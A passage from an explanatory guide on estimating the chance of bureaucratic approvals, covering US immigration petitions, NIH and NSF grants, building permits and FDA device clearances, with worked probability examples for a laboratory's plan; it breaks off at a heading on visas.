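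An applicant who looked up the latest full-year EB-1A approval rate in October 2025 would have expected a two-thirds chance of approval. Officers approved less than half of the petitions they decided that quarter, and less than a third by the following spring. The approval rate for waivers fell and then recovered, so waiver applicants who assumed the latest trend would continue would also have been misled. An AI assistant that learned these rates from older text could give a much less accurate estimate, because USCIS approved 95.7% of waivers in fiscal 2022.

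When an approval rate falls because more weak candidates applied, a strong candidate's chances may be unchanged, but if officers became stricter, everybody's chances fell. Both probably happened with the waiver. Requests rose by 81% between fiscal 2022 and 2023, after new guidance that probably attracted more marginal cases, according to the National Foundation for American Policy. The foundation blames the sharp fall in 2025 on the Trump administration, which issued no new regulations for the category. The backlog supports that explanation. USCIS began fiscal 2025 with 44,093 waiver petitions waiting and decided 35,395 during the year. If officers had worked strictly in order of arrival, every petition they decided would have been filed before the year began, so new applicants could not have caused the fall. However, applicants can pay for a faster decision, so officers do not work strictly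 in that order.

An overall approval rate can also be far from the rate for every type of petition it covers. USCIS approved 69.9% of petitions in the first preference category, which includes EB-1A, between October and December 2025. VisaNation Law Group's *FY 2026 Approval Rates Show Increased Scrutiny for EB-1A and EB-2 NIW* gives separate rates of 94.8% for outstanding professors and researchers, 97.0% for multinational executives and 47.5% for EB-1A. The 94.8% figure is the relevant rate for a scientist whose university will sponsor a petition as an outstanding researcher, and 47.5% is the relevant rate for one applying alone under EB-1A.

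A new rule can make a refusal rate obsolete at once. A proclamation of 16 December 2025 bars nationals of 19 countries, including Laos and Sierra Leone, from entering the United States on immigrant or temporary visas. It bars nationals of another 19, including Benin and Nigeria, from entering as immigrants, visitors, students or exchange visitors. If the laboratory's researcher is Nigerian and needs an exchange visa, the 57% refusal rate for Nigerian visitors in fiscal 2025 greatly understates the risk of refusal.

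### What the percentage leaves out

An approval rate can depend heavily on how withdrawn applications are counted. US employers need a certificate from the Department of Labor before they can bring in temporary workers for non-farm jobs. The department's *H-2B Temporary Non-Agricultural Program* (2026) reports that, between October 2025 and June 2026, it certified 12,512 applications, denied 946 and rejected 62, while employers withdrew 3,555. The department certified 93% of the applications that it either certified or denied, but only 73% of all those it processed. Some employers may have withdrawn to avoid a denial, which is in effect a refusal, while others may no longer have needed workers. The figures don't include the reasons, so the chance of certification for an employer who sees the application through probably lies between the two rates.

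The approval rate for planning applications in England has a similar gap, because it leaves out withdrawn applications. Authorities started the quarter with 107,500 applications, received 79,600 more, decided 68,400 and finished with 114,600, which implies that applicants withdrew about 4,100. Counting those as failures would lower the approval rate from 87% to 82%.

Funders' published success rates also leave out some failed applications. NSF's *Codebook* (2026) defines the rate as awards divided by awards plus declines, so a proposal that NSF returns without review for a missing section doesn't lower it. NIH also excludes applications that it returns or applicants withdraw before review. A planner who isn't sure of meeting the formal requirements should therefore expect a lower chance of approval than the published rate.

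A rate based on decisions also omits pending cases. At the end of September 2025, 74,392 waiver petitions were pending, about nine times the 8,324 that USCIS had decided in the previous three months. USCIS has also suspended processing inside the United States for people from 39 countries. Their cases count as neither approvals nor denials, so the suspension doesn't change the approval rate, even when it stops someone's plan completely. In England, authorities decided only 19% of major applications within the statutory 13 weeks. Most of the others took longer under an agreed extension, so a builder who needs permission by week 13 can't rely on the 87%.

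A refusal rate can leave out applicants who were turned away at an earlier stage. In fiscal 2025, USCIS denied 2.1% of H-1B petitions, which employers file for skilled workers. Most private employers can file a new petition only if the government picks their registration in an annual selection. The 2.1% excludes registrations that weren't picked, and it combines first petitions with requests to continue existing employment. Universities are exempt from the selection, so it would not affect the laboratory.

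A planner can sometimes adjust an approval rate to account for an earlier stage it leaves out. Between October and December 2025, USCIS approved 98.4% of second-preference petitions filed without the waiver. But these petitions normally require a labour certification first, which the waiver lets applicants skip. The US Department of Labor certified 104,028 of the 112,550 applications it processed between October 2025 and June 2026, or 92% (*Permanent Employment Program Selected Statistics, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Q3*, 2026). Multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate of roughly 91%, so the earlier stage explains only a small part of the gap between these petitions and the waiver's 42.6% approval rate.

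#### People, applications and rounds

The success rate per person can be higher than the rate per application, because some people apply several times a year. In fiscal 2025, 16.7% of people seeking a new R01, the standard NIH grant, or an equivalent received one (5,885 of 35,214; NIH 2026). The success rate per application for this type of grant was 13.0%, though that figure includes renewals, and several investigators can share one award. For a laboratory with a single application in review, the rate per application is the better starting point.

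The way resubmissions are counted also changes the rate. NIH's success rate treats two submissions for the same project in one fiscal year as a single application, but counts a resubmission in the next year again. Boise State University's *Award Rates, Success Rates, and Funding Rates Demystified* (2015) shows the effect for 2014, when NIH funded 9,241 applications. That was 18.1% of the total when resubmissions in the same year were merged and 17.0% when each counted separately. NIH's published rate therefore mixes first submissions with resubmissions, and doesn't show what share of projects are eventually funded.

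The State Department's visitor-visa figures are closer to final approval rates. The department counts a refusal as a visa issued if the applicant overcomes it before the end of the fiscal year, so applicants are refused at the first interview more often than the figures show.

#### Who applied

Canadians had a 53% refusal rate for US visitor visas in fiscal 2025, close to the rate for Nigerians. Most Canadians don't need a visa to visit the United States, so those who apply are an unusual group and probably include many people with something on their record. Their refusal rate doesn't show how an ordinary Canadian would fare. Rates can also be extreme when few people apply. The Federated States of Micronesia had a rate of 100%, and Liechtenstein's 0% may mean only that nobody applied.

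### The argument for starting from a base rate

A planner could ignore all these numbers and simply judge the application on its merits. The case for starting from the base rate instead has four premises:

1. The approver has already decided many comparable applications, and the planner can find out how many it approved.
2. The approver will decide the next ones in roughly the same way.
3. If the planner knows nothing that sets an application apart from the others in its group, its chance of approval is the group's approval rate.
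4. What planners believe about their own application is less reliable than the record, so it should adjust the rate and not replace it.

The first premise holds for large public programmes but fails for most purchasing offices. The second is weakest in US immigration, as the EB-1A figures show. Planners can compensate by using the most recent quarter's figures and allowing for a wider range of chances. They can also check for known changes, such as a new rule or, at the ERC, a jump in applications while the budget stays fixed. A guess made without a base rate is no more reliable, because the changes that make past figures misleading also affect the guess.

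The third premise depends on choosing the right group of applicants. NSF describes its funding rate as indicating "the probability of receiving an award", but this is true only when one knows nothing else about the proposal, and usually one does. At NIH, 19.6% of established investigators who applied for a new R01-type grant in fiscal 2025 received one. The rate was 10.0% for applicants new to NIH who had finished their training more than ten years earlier. A planner should use the rate for the group that matches the head of the laboratory.

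Narrower categories don't always give a more useful rate. In ERC (2026), success rates were 9.0% in life sciences, 8.6% in physical sciences and engineering, and 8.8% in social sciences and humanities. The ERC sets each panel's budget in proportion to the money its applicants request so that success rates will be similar, so splitting the figures by field adds almost nothing. Very narrow groups also contain few decisions. If a council decided 20 comparable applications last year, one more or one fewer refusal would change the rate by five percentage points. A sensible choice is the narrowest group that still has plenty of recent decisions and that differs from similar groups for a reason the planner can name.

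The base rate of refusal is usually a better guide to an application's chances than a judgment of the individual case, though people resist this idea. Grant reviewers disagree so much that one expert's opinion of a proposal is a weak guide to the next expert's. An AI model's estimate is also unreliable, because a single background detail can change it a lot. The base rate doesn't apply when a clear rule settles the case, such as when a traveller comes from a barred country or an applicant has missed the deadline.

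### Adjusting for a strong application

The obvious objection is that a strong applicant isn't average. That is correct, and the base rate can take it into account. The standard method uses odds, which are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature of an application points to approval. It is the share of approved applications that have the feature, divided by the share of refused applications that have it.

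Suppose a colleague with long experience of review panels calls the laboratory's NIH proposal strong. If the colleague says this about 60% of proposals that win funding and 30% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The base rate of 13% corresponds to odds of 0.13 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.15. Doubling the odds gives 0.30, or a chance of 23%. The praise raises the chance considerably from 13%, but the proposal will still probably fail. For the chance to reach 50%, the colleague would have to praise funded proposals nearly seven times as often as unfunded ones.

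NIH review panels discuss only some applications at length. In fiscal 2025, 6,065 early-stage investigators applied for new R01-type grants, 3,771 had at least one application discussed, and 1,144 received an award. Assuming that awards went only to people whose applications were discussed, an applicant's chance rises from 19% before review to 30% after learning that an application was discussed. Those with no application discussed can give up on that round. Applicants find out well before the final decision, so they can use the result in their plans.

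When planners make such adjustments, they often compare themselves with the wrong people. Everyone who petitions under EB-1A claims extraordinary ability, so a distinguished career mostly shows that the applicant belongs in the group. An adjustment should be based on something that sets the applicant apart from the other petitioners. Planners also often count the same fact twice. Someone who starts from the 19.6% rate for established NIH investigators can't then add points for being established.

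For most visas and permits, nobody publishes how often approved and refused applicants have a given feature, so planners have to guess the likelihood ratio. Writing the guess down still helps, because a planner who raises the estimated chance of approval from 13% to 60% can see that this implies a ratio of about 10 and ask whether any evidence is that strong. A weakness in the application should lower the estimate as readily as a strength raises it.

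### The chance of getting all four

The laboratory needs every one of its approvals. Suppose, after adjusting for its own case, it puts the chance of the grant at 0.30, the building permit at 0.80, the purchase at 0.95 and the visa at 0.85. These numbers are invented, and each stands for approval by the date the plan needs it. If the four decisions are independent, meaning that one result tells you nothing about the others, the chance of getting all four is

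0.30 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.19

The plan would fail about four times in five, although three of its four approvals look fairly safe. Even if the laboratory already had the grant, it would get all three of the other approvals only 65% of the time. Effort is better spent on the grant than on the purchase, because doubling the chance of the grant would raise the plan's chance of success from 19% to 39%, while making the purchase certain would raise it only to 20%.

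Real approvals are rarely independent, so a planner has to multiply together the chance of each approval given that all the earlier ones came through. The purchase depends on the grant, so the 0.95 is the chance of purchase approval once the grant has arrived. Before the grant decision is known, the chance of purchase approval is only 0.30 × 0.95, or about 0.29. A planner who put 0.29 into the multiplication would count the risk of a grant refusal twice and get 6% instead of 19%.

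The same cause can also affect several approvals. For example, a coming change in government policy might be either friendly or hostile to international research, with equal probability. If it is friendly, the grant has a 0.45 chance of approval and the visa 0.95. If it is hostile, the chances are 0.15 and 0.75. The averages are still 0.30 and 0.85, but the grant and visa are now more likely to be approved or refused together. This raises the chance of getting all four approvals from 19.4% to 20.5%, and the chance of being refused both the grant and the visa from 10.5% to 12%.

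When decisions on several applications tend to go the same way, a plan that needs every approval is more likely to succeed than if the decisions were independent, while a plan that relies on a backup is less likely to. For example, a laboratory that applies to two funders, with a 30% chance at each, has a 51% chance of at least one grant if the decisions are independent. The second application adds much less if both funders would reject the proposal for the same weakness.

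A planner who can't estimate how the approvals depend on one another can still set limits on the chance of getting all four. It can't exceed the chance of getting the least likely one, which is 30% here. With these numbers the lower limit is zero, because the refusals could in principle be spread so that at least one always occurs.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, against 50% for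 the first. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. They expected the same error to make people too optimistic about plans with many steps.

The chances of winning the two bets differ by only two percentage points, so the choice shows that people ranked them wrongly but not how much they overestimated the second. The odds of drawing marbles are also known exactly, which is never true of approvals. But *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a related error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together can't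 be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing. Similarly, a plan that names the instrument, the room and the researcher's start date may seem more likely to work than a vague one, although each additional approval it needs can only lower its chances.

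## Requests for more information

Even a single approval can take more than one round. Between October and December 2019, USCIS asked for more evidence on 57.5% of petitions for the L-1 visa, which multinational companies use to transfer staff to the United States. It later approved 54.9% of those petitions, according to *Latest USCIS Data Show RFE and Denial Rates Remained High* (2020), a summary of government data by the law firm Fragomen. Approval was therefore still more likely than not after a request, but a company that assumed it would only need to move the employee's start date back would have been wrong about 45% of the time.

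A request for more information is a new task with its own deadline. It requires evidence the applicant may not have, and the response can fail. The average L-1 petition's chance of approval fell from 73.1% at filing to 54.9% once a request arrived.

### The US procedure

A USCIS case can go through five steps under the federal regulation *Submission and adjudication of benefit requests* (eCFR).

1. Initial evidence. The applicant files the form and the fee with all the evidence that the regulations and the form's instructions require. If a required birth certificate doesn't exist, for example, the applicant must prove that and send something else, such as school records.
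2. First review. The officer approves the application if the evidence shows that the applicant qualifies, though for some benefits the officer must also decide that the applicant deserves approval. If initial evidence is missing, the officer may deny the application or ask for the evidence. If everything is there but doesn't show that the applicant qualifies, the officer may deny, ask for more, or send a Notice of Intent to Deny.
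3. Notice. A Request for Evidence lists what the officer wants and gives a deadline of at most 12 weeks. A Notice of Intent to Deny gives the grounds for the proposed denial and allows at most 30 days. USCIS cannot extend either deadline.
4. Response. The applicant can send everything requested, send part of it and ask for a decision, or withdraw. All the material must go in together. If the applicant doesn't reply, USCIS may deny the application as abandoned.
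5. Decision. The officer decides on the whole record, and must deny the application if the new evidence doesn't show that the applicant already qualified on the day of filing.

A Notice of Intent to Deny is worse than a request for more information. According to the Federal Register (2004), it indicates that USCIS has preliminarily decided to deny the application, sometimes because of damaging information the applicant doesn't know about.

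Under the filing-date rule in step 5, a response can only give better proof of what was already true on the filing date. If a university files a petition in April that falls short, a prize the scientist wins in June can't make up for it.

Some requests are also much harder to answer than others. A missing translation may take a few days to supply. But in fiscal 2018 the most common request on H-1B petitions was for the employer to establish that the job was a "specialty occupation", according to BAL's *USCIS* (2019), an alert from another law firm. To answer that, the employer has to persuade an officer who still has doubts after reading the petition, which takes more than finding a lost document.

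### First-round and final approval

A planner can combine the possible routes to approval in one formula:

P(approved) = (1 − r − d)a + rb

Here r is the chance of a request, d is the chance of an outright denial without one, a is the approval rate among the remaining cases, and b is the approval rate after a request. USCIS approves most of the remaining cases, but a can be below 100% because some get a Notice of Intent to Deny.

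USCIS requested more information on 57.5% of the L-1 petitions (r) and approved 54.9% of those (b), so it approved about 31.6% of all petitions after a request (rb). The overall approval rate was 73.1%, so USCIS must have approved about 41.5% of all petitions in the first round, without a request. Only 42.5% of petitions drew no request, so about 1% of all petitions failed without one. The figures don't show how many of those were denied outright.

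The table shows the same calculation for the other categories in Fragomen's summary, including the TN visa for Canadian and Mexican professionals. The last two columns are calculated from the other three and give shares of all petitions.

| Petition | Drew a request | Approved after a request | Approved overall | Approved without a request | Failed without a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 | 57.5% | 54.9% | 73.1% | 41.5% | 1.0% |
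| H-1B | 47.2% | 67.2% | 83.4% | 51.7% | 1.1% |
| TN | 27.9% | 56.6% | 87.5% | 71.7% | 0.4% |
| O-1 | 29.5% | 67.5% | 90.2% | 70.3% | 0.2% |

If the laboratory's researcher had needed an O-1 that winter, the university would have had about a 90% chance of approval only if it had time to answer a request for more information. If it filed so late that a request would delay the decision past the opening date, the chance of approval by that date would have been about 70%.

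Approval rates after a request are low at least partly because officers ask about petitions they doubt, many of which would have failed anyway. But a planner shouldn't assume that requests are a formality when they become common. Officers sent requests on fewer than a quarter of H-1B petitions in fiscal 2015 to 2017, and on 60% in the last three months of 2018. If officers had only become more willing to ask, they would have sent requests on stronger petitions too, and the approval rate after a request should have risen. Instead, it fell from 83% in fiscal 2015 to 61.5% in those three months, which suggests that officers had also raised the standard.

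These request rates are old, but newer approval rates can't replace them because they don't show how many petitions were approved without a request. USCIS approved 35,364 of the 38,433 L-1 petitions it decided in fiscal 2025, or 92.0%, according to Manifest Law, a law firm that tabulates the agency's data. If nearly every denial still followed a request, this rate could mean that 18% of petitions received requests and 55% of those were then approved, so 82% of all petitions were approved without a request. It could also mean that 40% received requests and 80% of those were then approved, so only 60% of all petitions were approved without one. The recent O-1 approval rates from Espinoza Jaen don't show the share approved without a request either.

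### The policy of August 2026

All of these figures predate 5 August 2026, when USCIS issued policy alert PA-2026-05, which lets officers deny an application for missing initial evidence without asking for it first. USCIS previously instructed officers to send a request or a Notice of Intent to Deny in such cases. Officers may also deny a complete application that doesn't show eligibility, so submitting every item on the form's checklist doesn't fully protect an applicant.

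Applicants who do get a request may now have less time to respond. Officers used to allow the full 12 weeks in most cases, but that is now only a maximum. For some forms, including applications to extend or change a temporary stay, the maximum is 30 days, according to Fragomen's lawyers in Hindustan Times' *Seeking US visa?*. USCIS has also stopped adding 14 days for notices it mails abroad, and adds only the three days that the regulations allow for any mailed notice. If an applicant sends any of the requested evidence, USCIS treats that as a request for a decision, even if the applicant meant to send the rest later.

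The policy took effect immediately and covers applications already pending. Someone who filed an incomplete application in June, expecting a request for more information, may therefore have lost that second chance in August.

USCIS says it changed the policy because the old one encouraged frivolous filings and "placeholder" applications, which people file incomplete to gain side benefits while they wait. It says these filings slowed processing and raised costs, which all applicants cover through their fees. It also considers it unfair that people who filed incomplete applications could get an earlier place in the queue than people who waited for their documents. The alert contains no figures on how many filings were frivolous.

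Lawyers worry about applicants who are not abusing the system. Angelo Paparelli, an immigration attorney, told SHRM, a human resources association, that a request had often become "the second round of case preparation". Colleen Caden, another attorney, said it was unclear what would persuade an officer to allow the full response time. Xiao Wang, who runs an immigration services company, said that people who leave out a document are usually not fraudsters, citing a family that didn't know a foreign birth certificate needed a certified translation. All three sell help with applications, so they benefit from nervous applicants, but the shorter deadlines and risk of denial they describe follow directly from the alert.

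The formula helps show what the two sides disagree about. If officers had denied outright one in five of the 2019 L-1 petitions that drew a request, 11.5% of all petitions would have moved from r to d. If those petitions were frivolous and would have failed anyway, overall approval would have stayed at 73.1%, and the approval rate after a request would have risen to 69%, because the remaining petitions that drew requests would have been stronger. If they were sound petitions that each lacked one document, and USCIS would otherwise have approved them all, overall approval would have fallen to 62% and the rate after a request to 44%. Future data could help settle the argument, although a stricter standard would also lower both rates, as it probably did for H-1B petitions in 2018.

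It is too early to measure the effect. Complete USCIS processing data run only to June 2026, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. The nearest precedent suggests that the effect on employers could be small. USCIS issued a similar directive in 2018 and kept it until June 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS directs adjudicators to deny more applications*. Officers made the 2019 decisions in the table under that directive, yet they denied only about 1% of L-1 and H-1B petitions without first requesting more information. But employers often have lawyers prepare their petitions, and families filing on their own may leave out required documents more often.

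A planner also shouldn't assume that the current policy will last. Until 2007, USCIS had to request missing initial evidence and give applicants 12 weeks to respond, according to the Federal Register (2007). Since then, agency policy has determined whether officers send a request. The agency told officers in 2013 to send one in nearly all cases, reversed that policy in 2018, and restored it in 2021 so that applicants could correct "innocent mistakes" (quoted in AILA's *USCIS Issues Updated Policy Guidance on RFEs and NOIDs*, 2021). It reversed the policy again with the 2026 alert.

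### When a plan counts on a second chance

Suppose the university petitions for the laboratory's researcher at the start of April. One required document, a letter from a foreign ministry, will take ten weeks to arrive. The plan is to file without it and send it when USCIS asks for it.

Under the old policy, this plan would probably have worked. If an officer had reviewed the file in week four and allowed the usual 12 weeks, the university would have had until week 16 to send a letter that arrived in week ten. Now the plan can fail in several ways. The officer may deny the petition in week four without asking for the letter, in which case the university generally loses its fee and has to start again. The officer may ask for the letter but allow only four weeks, so the deadline passes in week eight, before the letter arrives. Or the officer may ask for the letter and two other papers, and an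 administrator may send the two papers right away to show progress. USCIS would treat that partial response as a request for a decision and decide without the letter.

In a hypothetical example, the complete petition would have a 90% chance of approval. If the university files without the letter, it will get either a denial or a request, so the first term of the formula is zero. If the chance of an outright denial is 20% and the chance that the deadline is long enough is 75%, the approval rate after a request is 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%, and the petition's overall chance is 0.80 × 0.675, or 54%. Filing before the letter arrives therefore lowers the chance of approval by 36 percentage points.

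Filing before the letter arrives may not bring an earlier answer. When initial evidence is missing, any time limit on USCIS's processing starts again on the day the evidence arrives. If the officer asks for other kinds of evidence, the time limit only pauses. Early filing protects an applicant's priority date, which fixes their place in the queue for permanent residence, but a temporary visa for the researcher has no such queue. The university should wait for the letter, or ask for it ten weeks sooner.

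Waiting isn't always the safer choice. Someone whose permission to stay expires next week may have to file an incomplete application or lose their status. Caden advises employers to weigh the risks of filing too early against the risks of delay. Students face the same problem when they apply for permission to work after their degree. The University of Washington tells them in *USCIS Revises Policy on RFEs and NOIDs* not to assume they will get a chance to add missing documents.

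### Medical devices

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), requests are more common than they were for L-1 petitions, but applicants are more likely to succeed after getting one. Before selling many kinds of medical device, a maker must use a submission called a 510(k) to show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The FDA first checks whether the submission is complete enough to review. A submission that fails this check usually needs an extra round rather than being lost altogether. In fiscal 2025 the agency turned back 281 submissions at this stage and later accepted 243. Reviewers then aim to give a substantive response within 60 days. If they find serious deficiencies, they can send a request for Additional Information, which stops the review clock until the maker answers. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, reviewers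 try to resolve minor problems, such as a missing engineering drawing, informally while the clock keeps running.

FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers the 3,867 submissions from fiscal 2025 that passed the completeness check. By 30 June 2026, the agency had cleared 3,234 and refused 143. The published clearance rate of 95.8% counts only those two outcomes. Makers had withdrawn another 229 submissions, and the FDA had deleted 157, which it does when an applicant doesn't respond. The clearance rate for all closed submissions was 85.8%.

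Most of the submissions that reached a decision needed a second round. They averaged 1.69 rounds, so at most 69% can have had a second one. At least 60% spent 18 days or more back with the maker, which suggests the true share is between 60% and 69%. Even if every refusal, withdrawal and deletion came after a request for more information, makers who received a request still won clearance about four times in five.

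The FDA nearly always said yes, and it made 3,331 of its 3,377 decisions within its 90-day target. That target excludes the time the FDA spends waiting for the maker. With that time included, the average decision took 141 days, and a fifth took 237 days or more. A maker that planned to launch its product on day 90 would usually have been too early.

Makers of devices with no equivalent on the market use a different procedure, called a De Novo request, and their chances are much worse. According to FDA data, 71 requests from fiscal 2024 had closed by September 2025, after an average of 1.59 rounds. The agency granted 29 (41%), declined 18 and deleted 12, and makers withdrew the other 12. More than half of the failures ended without a refusal, so a fallback plan that began only when a refusal letter arrived would never have started in those cases.

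## Resubmission after a refusal

After a refusal, an applicant may be able to correct the same application, as when a building department sends drawings back with comments, or reapply with a new one, often for a new fee. The applicant may also be able to appeal, which means asking another authority to rule that the refusal was wrong. A company that loses a competitive purchase may be able to challenge the award by arguing that the buyer broke the rules when it chose another supplier. Answering a request for more information is different, because the approver has not yet refused the application.

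A planner who writes "if refused, try again" has to decide whether that means reapplying or appealing. If the drawings show a door that is too narrow, the applicant should correct them, since an appeal would fail. If the drawings meet the code and the reviewer misread them, there is nothing to correct. Some options may also be unavailable. An English developer can appeal against a refusal of planning permission, but a traveller whom a US consulate refuses for weak ties to home can only reapply.

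### If every attempt had the same chance

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of approval, however the earlier ones went. The chance of n refusals in a row is then (1 − p)^n, so

P(approved within n rounds) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and an applicant who can keep trying indefinitely needs 1/p rounds on average. If p is 0.4, the chance of approval within three rounds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and the average is 2.5 rounds.

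Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, used this formula to estimate how long researchers can go without a grant. At a funding rate of 20%, someone who submits one proposal a year has a 51% chance of winning nothing in three years. Submitting two a year cuts that to 26%, but the astronomers and psychologists in their survey reported that an average proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and the other investigators 55.

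### What a refusal reveals

The formula treats a refusal as bad luck, but it is also evidence about the application. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, with a 0.7 chance of approval in each round, and half are weak, with a 0.1 chance, and nobody knows which group they belong to. The first-round approval rate is still 40%. The approver refuses 60 of every 100 applicants, 15 of them strong and 45 weak. If all 60 try again, about 15 will succeed, so the chance in the second round is 25%. After a second refusal it is 16%. The chance of approval within three rounds falls from 78% to 62%, and the average number of rounds rises from 2.5 to 5.7, because weak applicants need an average of ten.

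If reviewers explain what was wrong and the applicant can fix it, the chance of approval might instead rise from 40% to 55% and then to 65%. For each of the three cases, the table shows the chance in each round for applicants who still have no approval.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Approved within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every time | 40% | 40% | 40% | 78% |
| Half strong, half weak | 40% | 25% | 16% | 62% |
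| Feedback improves each attempt | 40% | 55% | 65% | 91% |

All three cases have the same first-round approval rate, so a planner who knows only that rate can't tell which one applies.

Von Hippel and von Hippel checked whether past results matter among 50 researchers who had applied for US federal grants between 2009 and 2011 and again in 2012. Of the 35 who had won funding in the earlier period, 17 won again. Of the 15 who had won none, one succeeded in 2012. One success in 15 is too few to give a reliable rate, but a gap that wide would be very unlikely if both groups had the same chance. However, the study compares people and doesn't follow a single proposal through several rounds.

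A much larger study found that some applicants learn from refusals, but not all do. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, traced 776,721 applications for NIH's R01 grants by 139,091 investigators between 1985 and 2015. When a run of refusals ended in success, the last refused application scored better on average than the first, which would not happen if results were pure luck. But the runs were longer than luck alone would produce, whereas learning should have made them shorter.

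A mixture of strong and weak applicants would explain the long runs. Yin and colleagues think the main difference lies in how people revise. In their model, for each part of a proposal, an applicant either writes a new version or reuses the best recent one. People who look back at too few earlier attempts keep throwing away good parts, so they stop improving. As evidence, the researchers compared people who won funding after many refusals with people who had as many refusals and then stopped applying for at least five years. The two groups' first applications scored about the same, but only the eventual winners improved on their second attempt. For NIH, the evidence of that improvement is weak (p = 0.09). The winners also reapplied at shorter and shorter intervals.

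These groups had similar scores at the start partly because the comparison covers only people with long runs of refusals, which leaves out the strongest applicants. Differences between applicants may therefore still explain much of what happens after a first refusal. The study suggests that a planner should check whether the second score is better than the first before assuming that a third attempt will go better still.

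### Rounds of building permit review

Building permits probably come closest to the case where feedback helps, because reviewers apply a fixed code and list what the applicant must change. In Raleigh, North Carolina, a dozen or more specialists may comment on a complex application. According to the City of Raleigh's *Review Turnaround Times and Performance Dashboards*, the applicant then makes the changes and resubmits until the application meets all the criteria.

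The City of Fairfax's *Permit Review Metrics* (2025) gives an average of 2.29 submissions for commercial alterations in this small Virginia city, based on 68 permits issued in the 180 days before the report. This category is probably the best match for the laboratory's room. Home alterations took an average of 1.63 submissions. Fitting out commercial space for a new tenant took 2.5, though that average covers only ten permits. If every submission had the same chance of approval, an average of 2.29 would correspond to a 44% chance.

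So a plan that allows for only one submission will often run late, even if the city eventually approves the permit. The averages can't show how often the city does approve, because they cover only issued permits and leave out, for example, an owner who gave up after three rounds of comments.

Time is the main limit on repeated resubmission. For commercial alterations in Fairfax, each review after the first took 1.89 weeks on average and applicants took 2.11 weeks to resubmit, so each extra round added about four weeks. Applicants held the drawings for 3.67 of the 6.81 weeks in total, more than half the wait. A laboratory can therefore save time by booking its architect for corrections before the first comments arrive.

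### Research grants

In 2015, NIH funded 13.1% of new R01 applications and 33.5% of resubmissions, according to *Are You On the Fence About Whether to Resubmit?* (Lauer, 2016), a post from the NIH office that oversees grants to outside researchers. Applicants who resubmitted had read their reviews and could answer them, which probably helped. But applicants with good scores are also more likely to resubmit, so some of the difference may reflect who chose to try again.

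Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan (2021), in *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 11,808 medical school researchers whose first R01 application had failed and who later applied to NIH again. Of the applicants whose application the review panel had discussed, 81% resubmitted it, compared with 41% of those whose application the panel had set aside without discussion. Doyle and colleagues then matched people who resubmitted with people who sent in a new application instead, using traits such as age, publications and, where available, the review score.

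Applicants who resubmitted did much better. If their application had been discussed, their odds of winning any R01 within three years were 4.17 times as high, which in the study's statistical model means a chance of about 67% instead of 33%. If it had not been discussed, their odds were 2.81 times as high, a chance of about 46% instead of 23%. An unmeasured difference between the groups, such as private advice from an NIH official, would have to be very strong to account for these gaps. However, the comparison group includes people who applied only for smaller NIH grants and so could not have won an R01, which means the study probably exaggerates the benefit of resubmitting.

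For a laboratory that needs money for one particular instrument, the more relevant figure is the share of applicants who eventually won funding for their original project, which was 53.8% for those with a discussed application and 27.3% for those with an undiscussed one. These rates are lower than the three-year figures, which include many R01s for other projects. Even the lower rates leave out everyone who never applied to NIH again.

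*Evaluating a CTSA-funded pilot grant program* shows that the success rate of resubmissions can mislead when few refused applicants try again. The programme, which awards small research grants, received 2,343 applications and funded 657 of them (28%) in the first round. Applicants resubmitted 440 of the other 1,686, and 276 of those (62.7%) won funding. Someone who combined the two rates would expect 73% of projects to win funding within two rounds. The actual share was 39.8%, because nearly three-quarters of the refused applications were not resubmitted.

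Nobody knows how the applicants who did not resubmit would have done. An average refused project's chance on its second attempt was 16% if they would all have failed, and 63% if they would have done as well as those who did resubmit. A planner who has just received a refusal should ask whether the project resembles the ones that people usually resubmit, and can use the reviewers' scores to judge.

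Feedback also helps less when different people read the next version. The *White Paper on Improvements to the NASA Research and Analysis Proposal* (2020) criticizes NASA for treating each resubmitted proposal as new and for changing its review panels from year to year. In a small sample of 29 resubmitted proposals, the average merit score rose by half a point, but seven scored lower.

#### How many attempts a funder allows

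NIH's *Disposition of Applications* lets an unsuccessful applicant submit one revised version in a later review cycle. Doyle and colleagues give the time limit as 37 months. If the revision also fails, the applicant can submit the same idea as a new application, which NIH has allowed since 2014. Lauer reports that these applications do about as well as other new ones. A third attempt therefore appears to lose the advantage of a resubmission, so the planner should return to the base rate for new applications.

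Several recent changes at NIH make resubmission more constrained. NIH stopped letting certain applicants submit outside its standard due dates after 10 August 2026, according to UCSF's *Update of NIH Late Application Submission Policy and End of Continuous Submission*. It also limits each investigator to six applications a year, and a resubmission counts as one of them, according to a blog post by the software vendor Granted AI. Review panels now discuss fewer applications, and NIH has cut down the written summaries that applicants receive. These two changes will last at least through the October 2026 round, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Applicants may therefore get less feedback than in 2015.

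The competition can also change between rounds. Given the fall in success rates that NIH (2026) reports, an applicant who narrowly missed an R01 in fiscal 2023 and returned two years later with a better proposal faced an average chance of success that was 40% lower. The formula's assumption of a fixed p therefore fails even if the applicant and the reviewers stay the same.

### Visas

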